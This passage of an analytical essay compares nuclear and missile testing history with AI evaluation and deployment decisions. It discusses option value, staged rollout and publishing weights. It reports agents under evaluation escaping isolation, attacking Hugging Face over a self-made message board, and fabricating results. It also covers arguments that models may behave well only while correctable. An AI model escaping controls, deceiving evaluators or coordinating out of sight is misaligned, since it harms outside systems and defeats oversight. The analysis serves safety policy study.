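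The same gun design would not work with plutonium, and a small sample was enough to show it. In 1944 Emilio Segrè's group at Los Alamos found that reactor-made plutonium gives off so many stray neutrons that the chain reaction would start before the gun had brought the pieces together. The bomb would then blow itself apart with little effect. Los Alamos gave up the plutonium gun that July.

According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, had raised a more alarming possibility in 1942. His calculations suggested that the heat released by splitting heavy nuclei in a fission explosion might cause light nuclei in the atmosphere to join in a runaway fusion reaction. He took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who soon concluded that this would not happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set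 out the full argument in 1946 in report LA-602, which Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released.

LA-602 compares the rate at which fusing nitrogen nuclei would heat the air with the rate at which electrons in the hot air would radiate energy away. The reaction could spread only if the heating was faster than the loss. Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed a rate about as high as the size of the nuclei would allow, and they made similarly pessimistic assumptions wherever else they were unsure. The loss was still greater at every temperature they considered, but the margin narrowed as the air got hotter. They called further work highly desirable because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

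Calculations also cast serious doubt on the first design for a hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. In this design, a fission bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, with the help of tritium, a still heavier form. In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee, the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, reported that only an actual test would do much to show whether a given model worked. The committee said further theory would be useful but "could not be decisive".

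Calculations in 1950 nearly ruled out Teller's early design for a hydrogen bomb. The mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett worked through the ignition by hand early that year and found that it would take far more tritium than Teller had supposed. Ulam and Enrico Fermi then calculated that even if the deuterium did ignite, the burning would probably die out. Results from ENIAC, an early electronic computer, supported these findings later that year, and nobody ever built the design to check. They could reject the design by finding one step that failed, but to show that a hydrogen bomb would work, they would have had to get every step right, including any that nobody had thought of.

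### Questions settled by a test

Plutonium needed a different kind of bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of the metal until it is dense enough for a chain reaction. This implosion has to be almost perfectly even. Richard Rhodes writes in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) that physicists fired a full-sized bomb without plutonium two days before the real test, and their measurements suggested that the real bomb would fail. Bethe checked the analysis and found that the instruments could not have distinguished a good implosion from a bad one.

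The physicists bet on the size of the explosion in kilotons, each equal to 1,000 tons of TNT. According to Rhodes, Norman Ramsey chose zero, Robert Oppenheimer 0.3, George Kistiakowsky 1.4, Bethe 8 and Teller 45. Isidor Rabi joined late, took 18, and won. Some of these bets were probably jokes, but their range suggests how little anyone knew about how big the explosion would be.

The Trinity test, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, showed within seconds that implosion worked. Fermi dropped scraps of paper as the blast passed and estimated the yield at 10 kilotons from how far they moved. *Fermi at Trinity* (2021) puts this at about 40% of the modern value, but the estimate was good enough to declare the test a success. Determining the exact yield has taken much longer. The official figure is 21 kilotons, while *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (2021) gives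 24.8, plus or minus 2, based on samples of glass the explosion made from desert sand. *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device* (2026) examines the yield again.

The hydrogen bomb took more than one test. In May 1951 the United States exploded a device called George to see whether a fission bomb could start any fusion under ideal conditions. Herbert York recounts in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that working on the calculations for George led Teller and Ulam to the staged design before the test took place. In that design, a small fission bomb compresses and ignites a separate container of fusion fuel.

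Mike, the first test of a staged device, followed on 1 November 1952. Planners had expected about 5 megatons (5 million tons of TNT), but it released about 10. The forecast of the time needed was much more accurate. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, a memorandum sent to President Truman in November 1949, gave three years as the probable minimum, and the work took almost exactly that long. Mike proved the principle, but the device weighed about 80 tons and used liquid deuterium as fuel, so the air force could not drop it as a bomb.

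The designers of the first American hydrogen bomb to run on solid fuel used lithium deuteride. They knew that one form of lithium, lithium-6, produces tritium when a neutron hits it. They treated the other form, lithium-7, which made up about 60% of the lithium in the bomb, as almost inert. But the very fast neutrons in a fusion explosion also break lithium-7 into helium and tritium, and release another neutron. In the Castle Bravo test at Bikini on 1 March 1954, the bomb was two and a half times as powerful as expected.

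| Test | Expected yield | Measured yield |
|---|---|---|
| Trinity, July 1945 | Bets from 0 to 45 kilotons | 21 kilotons (official) |
| Mike, November 1952 | About 5 megatons | About 10 megatons |
| Castle Bravo, March 1954 | About 6 megatons | 15 megatons |
| Castle Romeo, March 1954 | About 4 megatons | 11 megatons |
| Castle Koon, April 1954 | About 1 megaton | 0.11 megatons |

Romeo exceeded its forecast for the same reason, because it used natural lithium, which is more than 90% lithium-7. Koon failed because its fission stage heated the fusion fuel too early. The designers had known since Mike that staging worked, but they still couldn't predict how well a new version would perform.

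Bravo's fallout reached inhabited atolls in the Marshall Islands, a group of American servicemen, and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. Physicists can measure in a laboratory how lithium-7 reacts with fast neutrons, and better measurements might have exposed the error before the explosion. Bravo resembles OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o because in both cases a much smaller test could have revealed the problem if somebody had thought to run it.

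The Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental missile, crashed on its first flight, on 15 May 1957, after a fire in one of its boosters. Asif Siddiqi's history *Challenge to Apollo* (2000) describes the failures that followed. The next rocket failed to leave the pad in June, and another spun out of control in July because of an electrical fault. On 21 August an R-7 flew the full distance to Kamchatka, but its dummy warhead broke up on the way down. Soviet engineers could calculate how much thrust the rocket needed but not which valve or wire would fail, and each flight revealed only the first serious fault. Sputnik, which an R-7 carried into orbit on 4 October, did not have to survive re-entry, so the Soviet Union could launch a satellite before it had a working weapon.

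### Questions that testing left open

Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance, describes a long dispute that hundreds of test flights did not settle, over whether American missiles would hit their targets in a war. The United States tested its land-based missiles mostly by firing them west from California to the Marshall Islands. In a war they would have flown north over the Arctic, where gravity differs slightly and no one had tested them. A test along that route would have crossed Canada and looked to the Soviet Union like an attack. In 1974 Congress also refused to pay for test launches from working silos in Montana.

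Engineers describe accuracy by the radius within which half the warheads land. Suppose that radius is 100 metres in tests, and a warhead has to land within 200 metres of a silo to destroy it. If the errors scatter evenly around the target, the warhead destroys the silo 94% of the time. If something about the northern route also shifts the centre of the scatter by 200 metres, that falls to 41%. More test flights to the Marshall Islands would refine the 100-metre estimate but would not reveal the shift, which would affect every missile on the northern route.

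The missiles' defenders replied that guidance engineers understood gravity well enough to correct for it. They may have been right, but MacKenzie argues that anyone who treats a test as evidence about war must first judge that the two are alike in the ways that matter, and the test cannot establish this. He also suggests that the people who produce the figures and outsiders hostile to the programme doubt them most, while those who use the figures without having produced them tend to be the most confident. A minister who receives a laboratory's test scores in a briefing is one of these users.

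The United States launched live nuclear warheads on several kinds of rocket, mostly to study explosions at high altitude. But it tested a long-range missile as a complete weapon, from launch to nuclear explosion at a distant target, only once. On 6 May 1962, the submarine *Ethan Allen* fired a Polaris missile over the Pacific, and its warhead exploded as planned. The test showed that the whole system could work, but gave little evidence of how often it would. Even if only 5% of such missiles worked, a single test would have had a 5% chance of success, so by the usual 95% confidence standard the result ruled out only reliabilities below 5%. Engineers later found a fault in this type of warhead that might have disabled as many as three quarters of one version. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1963, prohibited a repeat of the test.

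### What the tests told rivals

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. Within days an American weather plane collected radioactive dust over the northern Pacific, and on 23 September Truman told the public of the test. Most American atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build a bomb, and according to York it took four years and six weeks from Trinity. Most officials and members of Congress were astonished, because they had forgotten the forecast or never heard it. Physical evidence of a test persuaded people whom the accurate forecast had not, and within a few months Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb.

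The Soviet Union also learned from American tests, though how much is disputed. Spies had already supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, and Trinity and the attacks on Japan confirmed that it worked. York writes that a careful analysis of fallout from the Mike test may well have helped Soviet designers find their own way to a staged bomb, which they tested in November 1955. Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews made a stronger version of this claim in *The H-Bomb: Who Really Gave Away the Secret?* (1990). The claim is physically plausible, because American chemists found two new elements in Mike's debris that form only when uranium absorbs many neutrons almost at once. This would have suggested to an expert that the fuel had been highly compressed.

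Yuli Khariton, who directed the Soviet weapons laboratory, and other veterans denied it, saying that the Soviet Union could not yet collect and analyse such samples properly. Andrei Sakharov, one of the bomb's main designers, recalled in his *Memoirs* that he and a colleague gathered fresh snow to look for traces, and that a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. Designers have an interest in saying that they worked everything out themselves, but the story about the drain is believable because it is embarrassing.

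Even without the debris, Soviet physicists could tell from Mike that a much better design existed. Their own test of August 1953 used some fusion but was only tens of times as powerful as an ordinary atomic bomb. York thinks they would probably have taken some years longer to reach the staged design without Mike. Knowing that a solution exists can greatly help a laboratory decide where to look, and a tester can hardly hide that it exists if the explosion is large enough.

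Missile tests could convince a rival when an announcement did not. When the Soviet news agency reported the R-7's August flight, many people in the West doubted it. Sputnik convinced them because anyone with a suitable radio could pick up its signal. Accuracy was much harder to judge from outside. In 1985 the Central Intelligence Agency concluded that the Soviet SS-19, which it had feared could destroy missile silos, was considerably less accurate than the agency had believed.

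### The proposal to postpone the hydrogen bomb test

Calculation could not prove that a hydrogen bomb would work, so nobody could rely on one without testing it. This also offered a way to stop its development. Fermi and Rabi, who both sat on the General Advisory Committee, proposed in a minority statement to its 1949 report that the United States invite other countries to pledge not to develop such weapons. They expected American instruments to detect any test abroad, so the pledge would not need inspectors. Henry Smyth, one of the atomic energy commissioners, added that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed, an early case of what economists call option value.

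Truman chose to go ahead in January 1950. The idea returned in 1952 in the State Department's Panel of Consultants on Disarmament, which Oppenheimer chaired. The department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record that on 6 May Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the war, suggested, only as an illustration, a mutual promise not to test a hydrogen bomb. The United States could tell whether Soviet leaders had kept their word without having to enter Soviet territory. John Ferguson, a State Department official, objected that the United States was insisting in disarmament talks that inspection come first, and that a pledge without it would suggest inspection was unnecessary. Allen Dulles, then at the CIA, suggested that each country might invite the other to its next atomic test, which is close to what the two governments did in the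 Joint Verification Experiment of 1988.

The panel then recommended postponing Mike, which was due three days before a presidential election. It argued that the test would be a point of no return and that a new president should have the chance to seek a ban first. Barton Bernstein's history, *Crossing the Rubicon* (1989), describes how senior officials rejected the proposal in October. Robert Lovett, the defence secretary, wanted the idea put out of mind at once.

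McGeorge Bundy, the panel's former secretary, wrote about the missed opportunity in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Bush had taken the case to Secretary of State Dean Acheson, but it never reached Truman. By then the programme had too much technical success and political support for Acheson to try to change the plan. Secrecy had kept the idea's supporters from arguing for it in public since 1949, and leaders who had learned to distrust the Soviet Union were slow to see the weapon itself as a shared danger. Bundy stresses that a test ban could have prevented the hydrogen bomb only if it came before the first successful test.

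The risk of a delay is easier to estimate now than it was in 1952. York considered a pessimistic case in which the United States holds back until the Soviet test of August 1953, and the Soviet Union still tests a staged bomb in November 1955. He thinks the United States would have had its own between September 1955 and April 1956. A gap of a few months would hardly have mattered, because producing large numbers of a new weapon takes years and the United States already had a large stockpile of fission bombs. Bundy finds this persuasive on technical grounds. He adds that a president who had held back alone would have suffered terrible political damage when the Soviet test came, which is the case for a mutual pledge over unilateral restraint.

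Bundy doesn't claim that Stalin would have agreed. He also passes over how hard it would have been to define what the pledge covered. American designers wanted to use a little fusion to boost ordinary fission bombs, and the General Advisory Committee strongly favoured this. The Soviet bomb of August 1953 used more fusion than that but was not a true hydrogen bomb. The two governments would have had to draw a line somewhere between such devices and then agree on which side of it an explosion fell, using dust collected thousands of miles away. That seems hard but not hopeless, since debris reveals a good deal about how a bomb worked.

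### What made a question calculable

Physicists could settle on paper whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere because they only needed to know which of two rates was larger. The answer stayed the same even when they used the most dangerous plausible value for every unknown number. The Bravo designers were trying to predict the bomb's actual yield, which depended on a reaction they had misjudged.

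Yet the same cautious method could have warned the designers. They expected 6 megatons from Bravo, and about 40% of its lithium was lithium-6. If they had assumed that lithium-7 would react just as well and that the yield would rise in proportion, they would have got 15 megatons. This is close to the measured yield partly by luck, since the real physics is more complicated. But the designers could have decided to clear a larger area of sea without knowing what lithium-7 would do, by asking how large the explosion could be if they were wrong about it.

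Engineers could calculate how the uranium gun would work because its parts behaved in the bomb much as they did in separate tests. Implosion depended on how explosives and plutonium acted together at extreme pressure, and a rocket depends on thousands of parts that shake and heat one another. An AI model is more like an implosion bomb or a rocket than like the gun, so a good forecast of its loss is not enough to predict what people will be able to do with it.

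An AI developer who tried to use LA-602's method would have trouble finding the most dangerous plausible value. The physicists could rely on known limits, such as the size of a nucleus. A model's loss cannot fall below zero, but no known law limits how useful or harmful a model with a given loss can be.

Takeoff most resembles the ignition problem, because both depend on whether a process produces enough to sustain itself. In the growth model, progress accelerates if *r* exceeds 1, much as the air would burn if it gained heat faster than it radiated it away. But Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply estimates of *r* from 0.4 to 2.1. Anyone who followed the Los Alamos policy of exaggerating the danger would have to use 2.1, a value at which progress does accelerate.

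## When an experiment cannot be undone

Physicists could calculate that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but no calculation can yet rule out a disaster from AI. Someone therefore has to decide whether to go ahead or wait. Waiting helps only if more information arrives in the meantime, and going ahead teaches something useful only if people can still act on what they learn.

### What waiting is worth

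Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop wild land now or wait. Nobody can restore a valley once it has been built on, but an owner who leaves it untouched can still build there later. Economists use the term option value, or sometimes quasi-option value, for the value of keeping such a choice open until more is known. The OECD credits the idea to Claude Henry as well, who also published on it in 1974.

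Suppose a developer can deploy an AI system now or one period later. The system has a 0.7 probability of being safe. Deploying now earns 10 immediately. In the later period, the system earns 100 if it is safe and loses 150 if it is harmful.

| What the developer does | Value if the answer arrives anyway | Value if the answer comes only from deploying |
|---|---|---|
| Deploys now and cannot withdraw | 10 + 70 − 45 = 35 | 35 |
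| Waits | 70 | 70 − 45 = 25 |
| Deploys now and can withdraw | 10 + 70 = 80 | 80 |

Suppose a system has a 70% chance of being safe, which would gain 100, and a 30% chance of being unsafe, which would lose 150. The expected gain from deploying it is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25. A developer that waits and learns whether the system is safe will deploy it only if it is. A developer that waits and learns nothing faces the same odds as before, and will then deploy because an expected gain of 25 is better than none.

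Arrow and Fisher's option value is the difference in value between waiting with an answer and waiting without one, here 70 − 25 = 45. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, warn against confusing it with the net advantage of waiting over deploying, here 70 − 35 = 35. Unlike the option value, the net advantage can be negative. If deploying yielded 50 immediately instead of 10, deploying irreversibly would be worth 75, more than the 70 from waiting, even though the option value would still be 45. Irreversibility is therefore a reason against deploying, but the benefits can outweigh it.

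The right-hand column gives less support to "we have to build it to find out" than it seems to. Deploying irreversibly beats waiting by 35 to 25, but only because it yields 10 immediately. The developer gains nothing from what it learns, because by then it can no longer change anything. Learning by deploying has value only if the developer can withdraw the system or starts with a deployment small enough to leave most of the decision open.

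Suppose the developer deploys irreversibly to a tenth of its users, and this reveals the answer. It earns 1 now. Later it either serves everyone with a safe system or bears a tenth of the loss, so the plan is worth 1 + 70 − 4.5 = 66.5. That is almost as good as getting the answer by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann therefore ask whether development is necessary to produce the information and, if so, how much. An oil company has to drill to learn whether a field off California holds enough oil to sell. But biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants before anyone clears the land, and Fisher and Hanemann think that most uncertainty about environmental harm can also be studied before development.

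AI has questions of both kinds, because a laboratory can test many of a model's abilities but not everything people will do with it.

### Economic models of learning about AI

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that people learn about the dangers of AI just by waiting. In their model, AI may or may not be the kind of technology that leads to a disaster. If it is, the disaster arrives at a random time that does not depend on how many industries have adopted AI. Each year without a disaster is therefore weak evidence that AI is not that kind of technology. If a disaster does happen, only some of the industries using AI can return to the old technology.

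In their example, the initial chance that AI is disastrous is 20%, and such a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the industries using AI could not switch back, and the damage would be between one and five times an industry's output. If no disaster has happened after 20 years, the estimated chance that AI is disastrous falls to about 8%, and after 40 years it falls to about 3%. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to adopt AI slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if AI raises the growth rate from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if AI raises it to 3.8%.

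In the model, faster growth in AI's productivity slows adoption when the damage is large. One reason is that damage is proportional to how productive AI has become, so faster growth also means a bigger disaster. Another is that faster growth puts more of AI's value in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little of it. If the damage is smaller than what AI produces, faster growth speeds up adoption.

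Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces the assumption about learning. In his main model, people can discover harm only by using AI, and the chance of noticing it equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. He compares the best first step with what a regulator would choose if learning were impossible. An optimistic regulator is one who expects, on present evidence, that AI will do more good than harm.

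| How people learn about harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if optimistic, perhaps faster if pessimistic |
| By research, without using AI | No change | Adopt more slowly if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Suppose AI brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 50% chance that it is harmful and also does damage of 25 in each. The first period is worth 10 − 12.5 = −2.5 on average, so a regulator who could learn nothing would ban AI. If one period of use by everyone reveals whether AI is harmful, and the regulator can then withdraw it, the second period is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average. The two periods together are worth 2.5, so the regulator should allow AI even though she expects it to do more harm than good in the first.

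If adoption is irreversible, Gans's assumption about learning favours deploying to only some users at first. In the earlier example, a developer that first deploys to a share *x* of users can expect a value of 25 + 55*x* − 45*x*². The middle term is added because wider use brings more immediate benefit and makes harm easier to notice. The last term is subtracted because the developer cannot withdraw the system from those users. The best share is about 61%, which gives a value of 42, compared with 35 for deploying to everyone. This share is much larger than the one-tenth trial because a small trial would usually miss the harm.

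The right assumption probably depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory learning works when a product behaves in use much as it did in testing, as drugs and building materials do, but works less well when people change their behaviour in response to AI. A short trial in a school might show that students lose motivation because AI does their homework, but end before they start learning more from AI tutors. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans argues for more small experiments instead of a pause, while we can still limit the damage.

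Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also accept that early adoption might help people learn, which would favour trying AI in a few industries first. A bigger problem is that their model treats AI as one technology that either is or isn't disastrous. Twenty years without a disaster would be reassuring if the technology stayed the same, but developers replace their AI systems every few months, and a safe year with an old system may reveal little about a new one.

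*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer who is more optimistic than the regulator and bears only part of any harm. Making the developer pay for harm afterwards does not fix this, because an optimistic developer expects to owe little. Charging for expected harm in advance would work only if the regulator knew what the developer believed, and a developer could pay less by pretending to be pessimistic. In this model, the best policy for a risky system is a compulsory trial with a limited group of users, after which the regulator approves or withdraws the system. More than 50 financial regulators have run schemes of this type since Britain introduced one in 2015. The paper describes Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a voluntary version.

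They also quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said the only way to address risks that are hard to imagine in advance is to "ship product and learn". If he is right that nothing else will reveal these risks, the right-hand column of the first table applies. That supports shipping a product that OpenAI can withdraw, or starting with few users, but not a large release that nobody can reverse.

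When release is irreversible, Guerreiro and colleagues' policy becomes a yes-or-no decision based on whether the expected benefits exceed the expected harm. But they get this result by giving the second period no weight, so anything learned from a trial has no value in their model. The one-tenth trial in the earlier example is irreversible for its users but still worth far more than either a full release or a ban. Before ruling out trials, a regulator should therefore ask how many people a trial would irreversibly affect.

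### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that the chance of reversing adoption falls as a technology spreads, whereas the economists treat it as fixed. A society can easily change a technology while it is new, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, people have built their work and institutions around the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

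Acemoglu and Lensman give schools as an example. Once pupils and teachers use language models every day, it may be impossible to remove them, even if they turn out to harm learning. Programmers may already be at this stage, since many refused to join METR's second trial if it meant doing some tasks without AI. OpenAI could roll back its flattering update to GPT-4o within a day, but it was replacing one version of a chatbot with another. A government would find it much harder to make companies stop using chatbots altogether.

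Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised decision-makers to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. In the first table, the ability to withdraw raises the value of deploying from 35 to 80, so a developer should be willing to pay up to 45 for it. A hospital could preserve some of this ability by keeping staff who can still do the work without AI. Gans suggests paying researchers to develop several kinds of AI, even if one dominates the market, so that a regulator who discovers a serious harm has something safer to switch to. He cites nuclear power, where military needs shaped the choice of early reactor designs and the industry then found it hard to switch to others.

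These measures work against harms that build up over years, but they would do little against a sudden harm that removed people's ability to respond.

### The argument that there is only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that losing control of a superhuman AI could not be undone. Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail and fixing what went wrong. They can do this with AI only while the systems are too weak to overpower people. The first system strong enough to do so has to behave well even though all earlier tests took place when a takeover was impossible. If it behaves badly, nobody will be able to fix it.

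A model might behave well in every test, however careful, because its developers can correct it or switch it off, and behave differently when they can't. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can't repair once it is far away. Some probes have failed despite years of careful work because space differed from the test chamber in a way nobody had allowed for.

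One reply is the argument for iterative deployment, which OpenAI has defended on the grounds that AI improves continuously. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, the systems people can test will not differ greatly from the first one whose failure could not be undone. Models will attempt deception before they are good at it, so developers will see failures while they are still small. Developers can also use trusted models to monitor newer ones.

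Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that progress is continuous and still object that some step, however small, takes AI past the point where people can stop it. Small steps help if survivable failures come first and show developers the right fix, but they help less if developers only train away the visible symptom, or if a model capable of a takeover can also hide its intentions.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject an earlier step in the argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning what people let it control. They argue that a company would not let an AI system run anything important until it had proved reliable in less important work, and that laws and slow-moving organisations add delay. People can also limit what a system can access, monitor it and keep the means to shut it down. They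 think a society should mostly invest in resilience, so that no single failure is fatal, because policies based on speculation about superintelligence could make society more fragile.

If they are right, there will be many tries. Their case is strongest for harm that can happen only if an institution such as a hospital or bank hands authority to an AI system. It is weaker for harm from a system that can take access nobody gave it, as AI agents did during a test in July 2026.

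### When the test itself does harm

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes internal evaluations of how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. During these evaluations, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased OpenAI research model was mainly responsible. It was running with reduced safeguards, as models often do in such evaluations, because testers learn little about a model's ability to attack if it refuses to try.

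The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR's independent review found about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, where earlier accounts had suggested one or two. Nobody had told them to attack the company. They were apparently trying to find out how to get past the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents also got into other outside systems, including those of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

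METR had already recorded 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading developers' agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents did things their users had not wanted, some escaped their test environments, and some made up results. These cases make it harder to blame the July attack on one badly configured test, although most of them may have been minor, and faking a result is very different from attacking a company.

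The economic models leave out this kind of harm. A model with no customers attacked Hugging Face, but Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a system's harm to outsiders is proportional to its number of users, so a test without users would be harmless. In Gans's account, the only drawback of learning in the laboratory is the time it takes.

A laboratory that ignores such harm will run too many tests. The small trial described earlier, which was right 80% of the time, was worth up to 16 to the laboratory. Suppose it costs the laboratory 8 to run and has a 5% chance of doing damage of 200 to other people. The trial looks worthwhile to the laboratory, but the expected harm to others is 10, which brings the total cost to 18, more than the answer is worth. The people who might be harmed have no say in whether the trial goes ahead.

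Better isolation would reduce that risk, and it is probably still safer to discover a dangerous ability in an evaluation than after release. The attack also partly supports the case for iterative deployment, because people survived a serious failure, outside investigators looked into it, and OpenAI later paused some of its work. Narayanan and Kapoor could add that the agents' goal seems to have been a better test result, not control over anything important.

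But OpenAI had a warning about two weeks before the attack. On 27 June, Axios reports, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using a message board that the agents had improvised. The staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. That may have been reasonable given what they knew, since a team that stopped for every alert would never finish a test. But the case for learning from small failures depends on people recognising them when they happen, and here the staff saw the sign and misjudged its importance.

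METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Without that access, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer has found the cause or only blocked the method the agents used.

### What a safe record proves

Before July, OpenAI could have pointed to many evaluations that had ended without an attack on another company. Laplace's rule of succession shows how much confidence such a record justifies. If every possible failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, the chance that the next run fails after *n* safe ones is 1/(*n* + 2), which is 1 in 10 after eight safe runs.

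The 10% figure depends heavily on the starting assumption because eight runs are so few. Someone who began with good reasons to expect safety would put it lower. But eight safe runs rule out only failure rates above 31% by the 95% standard used earlier, so a rate well above 10% would also fit the results.

Whether a 10% risk of failure is acceptable depends on the stakes. If a safe run gains 100 and a failure loses 150, the next run has an expected value of 90 − 15 = 75. If a failure would lose 10,000, the expected value is 90 − 1,000 = −910. Under Laplace's rule, the developer would need 99 safe runs to raise that to zero.

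Laplace's rule also assumes that the runs repeat the same experiment, but successive AI models differ. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a model able to escape its developer's control would do so, and none of the first eight models had that ability. Those eight would have been safe whether or not a model with that ability would escape, so the estimate should stay at 30%, no matter how many more models that lack it are run.

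Most real cases fall in between. If there is an 80% chance that the ninth model is like the others and a 20% chance that it has the new ability, the risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. More safe runs with the old models would reduce the 8% that comes from the first possibility, but not the 6% that comes from the second. To reduce the 6%, the developer would have to find out whether the new model has the ability, or find evidence about how a model with that ability would behave. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can get good enough evidence about that behavior in advance, while their critics think developers will get it from weaker models.

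### Publishing the weights

Even if a developer has built and tested a model without losing control of it, publishing the model's weights is a second irreversible step. The developer cannot recall the copies, as Stability AI found after Stable Diffusion leaked. People who download the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. They may also make it more capable by connecting it to better software, so it may eventually be able to do more than it did in tests before publication.

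Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers study the model directly, lets companies run it without sending their data to a supplier, and protects users from losing it if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its terms. These benefits depend partly on the developer being unable to take the model back, which makes the decision to publish harder than it would be if irreversibility were only a drawback.

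Offering the model on hosted computers first keeps open the choice of whether to publish it. In the first table, a developer that can withdraw its system gets 80. Publishing at once, with the same later gains and losses, would do better only if it yielded more than 55 in the first period instead of 10. Delaying publication therefore looks attractive unless the immediate benefits of publishing are very large.

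Hosting a model cannot reveal everything that might happen if its weights were published. While the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can watch for abuse and block it, so the worst uses may never appear. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to fill this gap by training a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They concluded that it was still less capable than one of OpenAI's existing closed models. Such tests can answer part of the question without publishing anything, but they are limited by the researchers' skill and budget, and people who download a model have years to try other methods.

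The value of waiting also depends on what other developers do. If a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, a developer that keeps its own weights private prevents little of the harm and gives up the benefits of publishing. This argument is easy to misuse, because "equally capable" is often a guess, and two developers might each publish because they expect the other to. If both would rather wait for better evidence, they need some way to assure each other that neither will publish first.

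## How the leading developer comes to know what its rivals do not

Two developers could more easily agree to hold back their models if each knew what the other had built. Before anyone tries a new training method, neither knows whether it works, and this shared ignorance need not by itself prevent an agreement. Once one developer tries the method, it knows the result and its rivals don't. They may not even know that anyone ran the test. If the method works, the developer can use the new model on its own code and experiments (internal deployment) for months before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. If the method fails, only that developer knows not to try it again.

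### What developers keep inside

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report in Axios, cites more than two dozen unnamed sources. According to the summary in Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the sources say the unreleased models outperform every released one in mathematics, science and AI research but are harder to control in internal tests, and that some may never reach the public. Outsiders cannot check most of what the sources told Mills.

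Outsiders could check one result, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpoge produced with Claude. *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), an account of the Axios report by the partisan site Freedom Bunker, says he used an unreleased research version. According to Exame, the communities behind the proof checker Lean and its library Mathlib said they had verified the result. Mathematicians therefore learned something about what the model could do before they could use it, but not how Anthropic had trained it.

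Developers also restrict access to some models they release. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to anyone but limits Claude Mythos 5.2 mainly to organisations that pass its checks. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. A rival can buy Fable and measure its general ability but can't easily find out how well the model would carry out an attack.

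A developer can sell access to a model while keeping its methods secret. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, partly because of competition.

METR's work in 2026 shows outsiders some of the gap between internal and public capability. Its May report was a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. In its later study of Anthropic, METR needed data on unreleased models to see the acceleration clearly.

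### How secrets get out

Rivals can test a model as soon as it is on sale, and they may be able to train their own models on its answers. Researchers also change employers, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still forbids them from handing over confidential methods, but a researcher who knows that an expensive experiment failed may not suggest it to her new colleagues.

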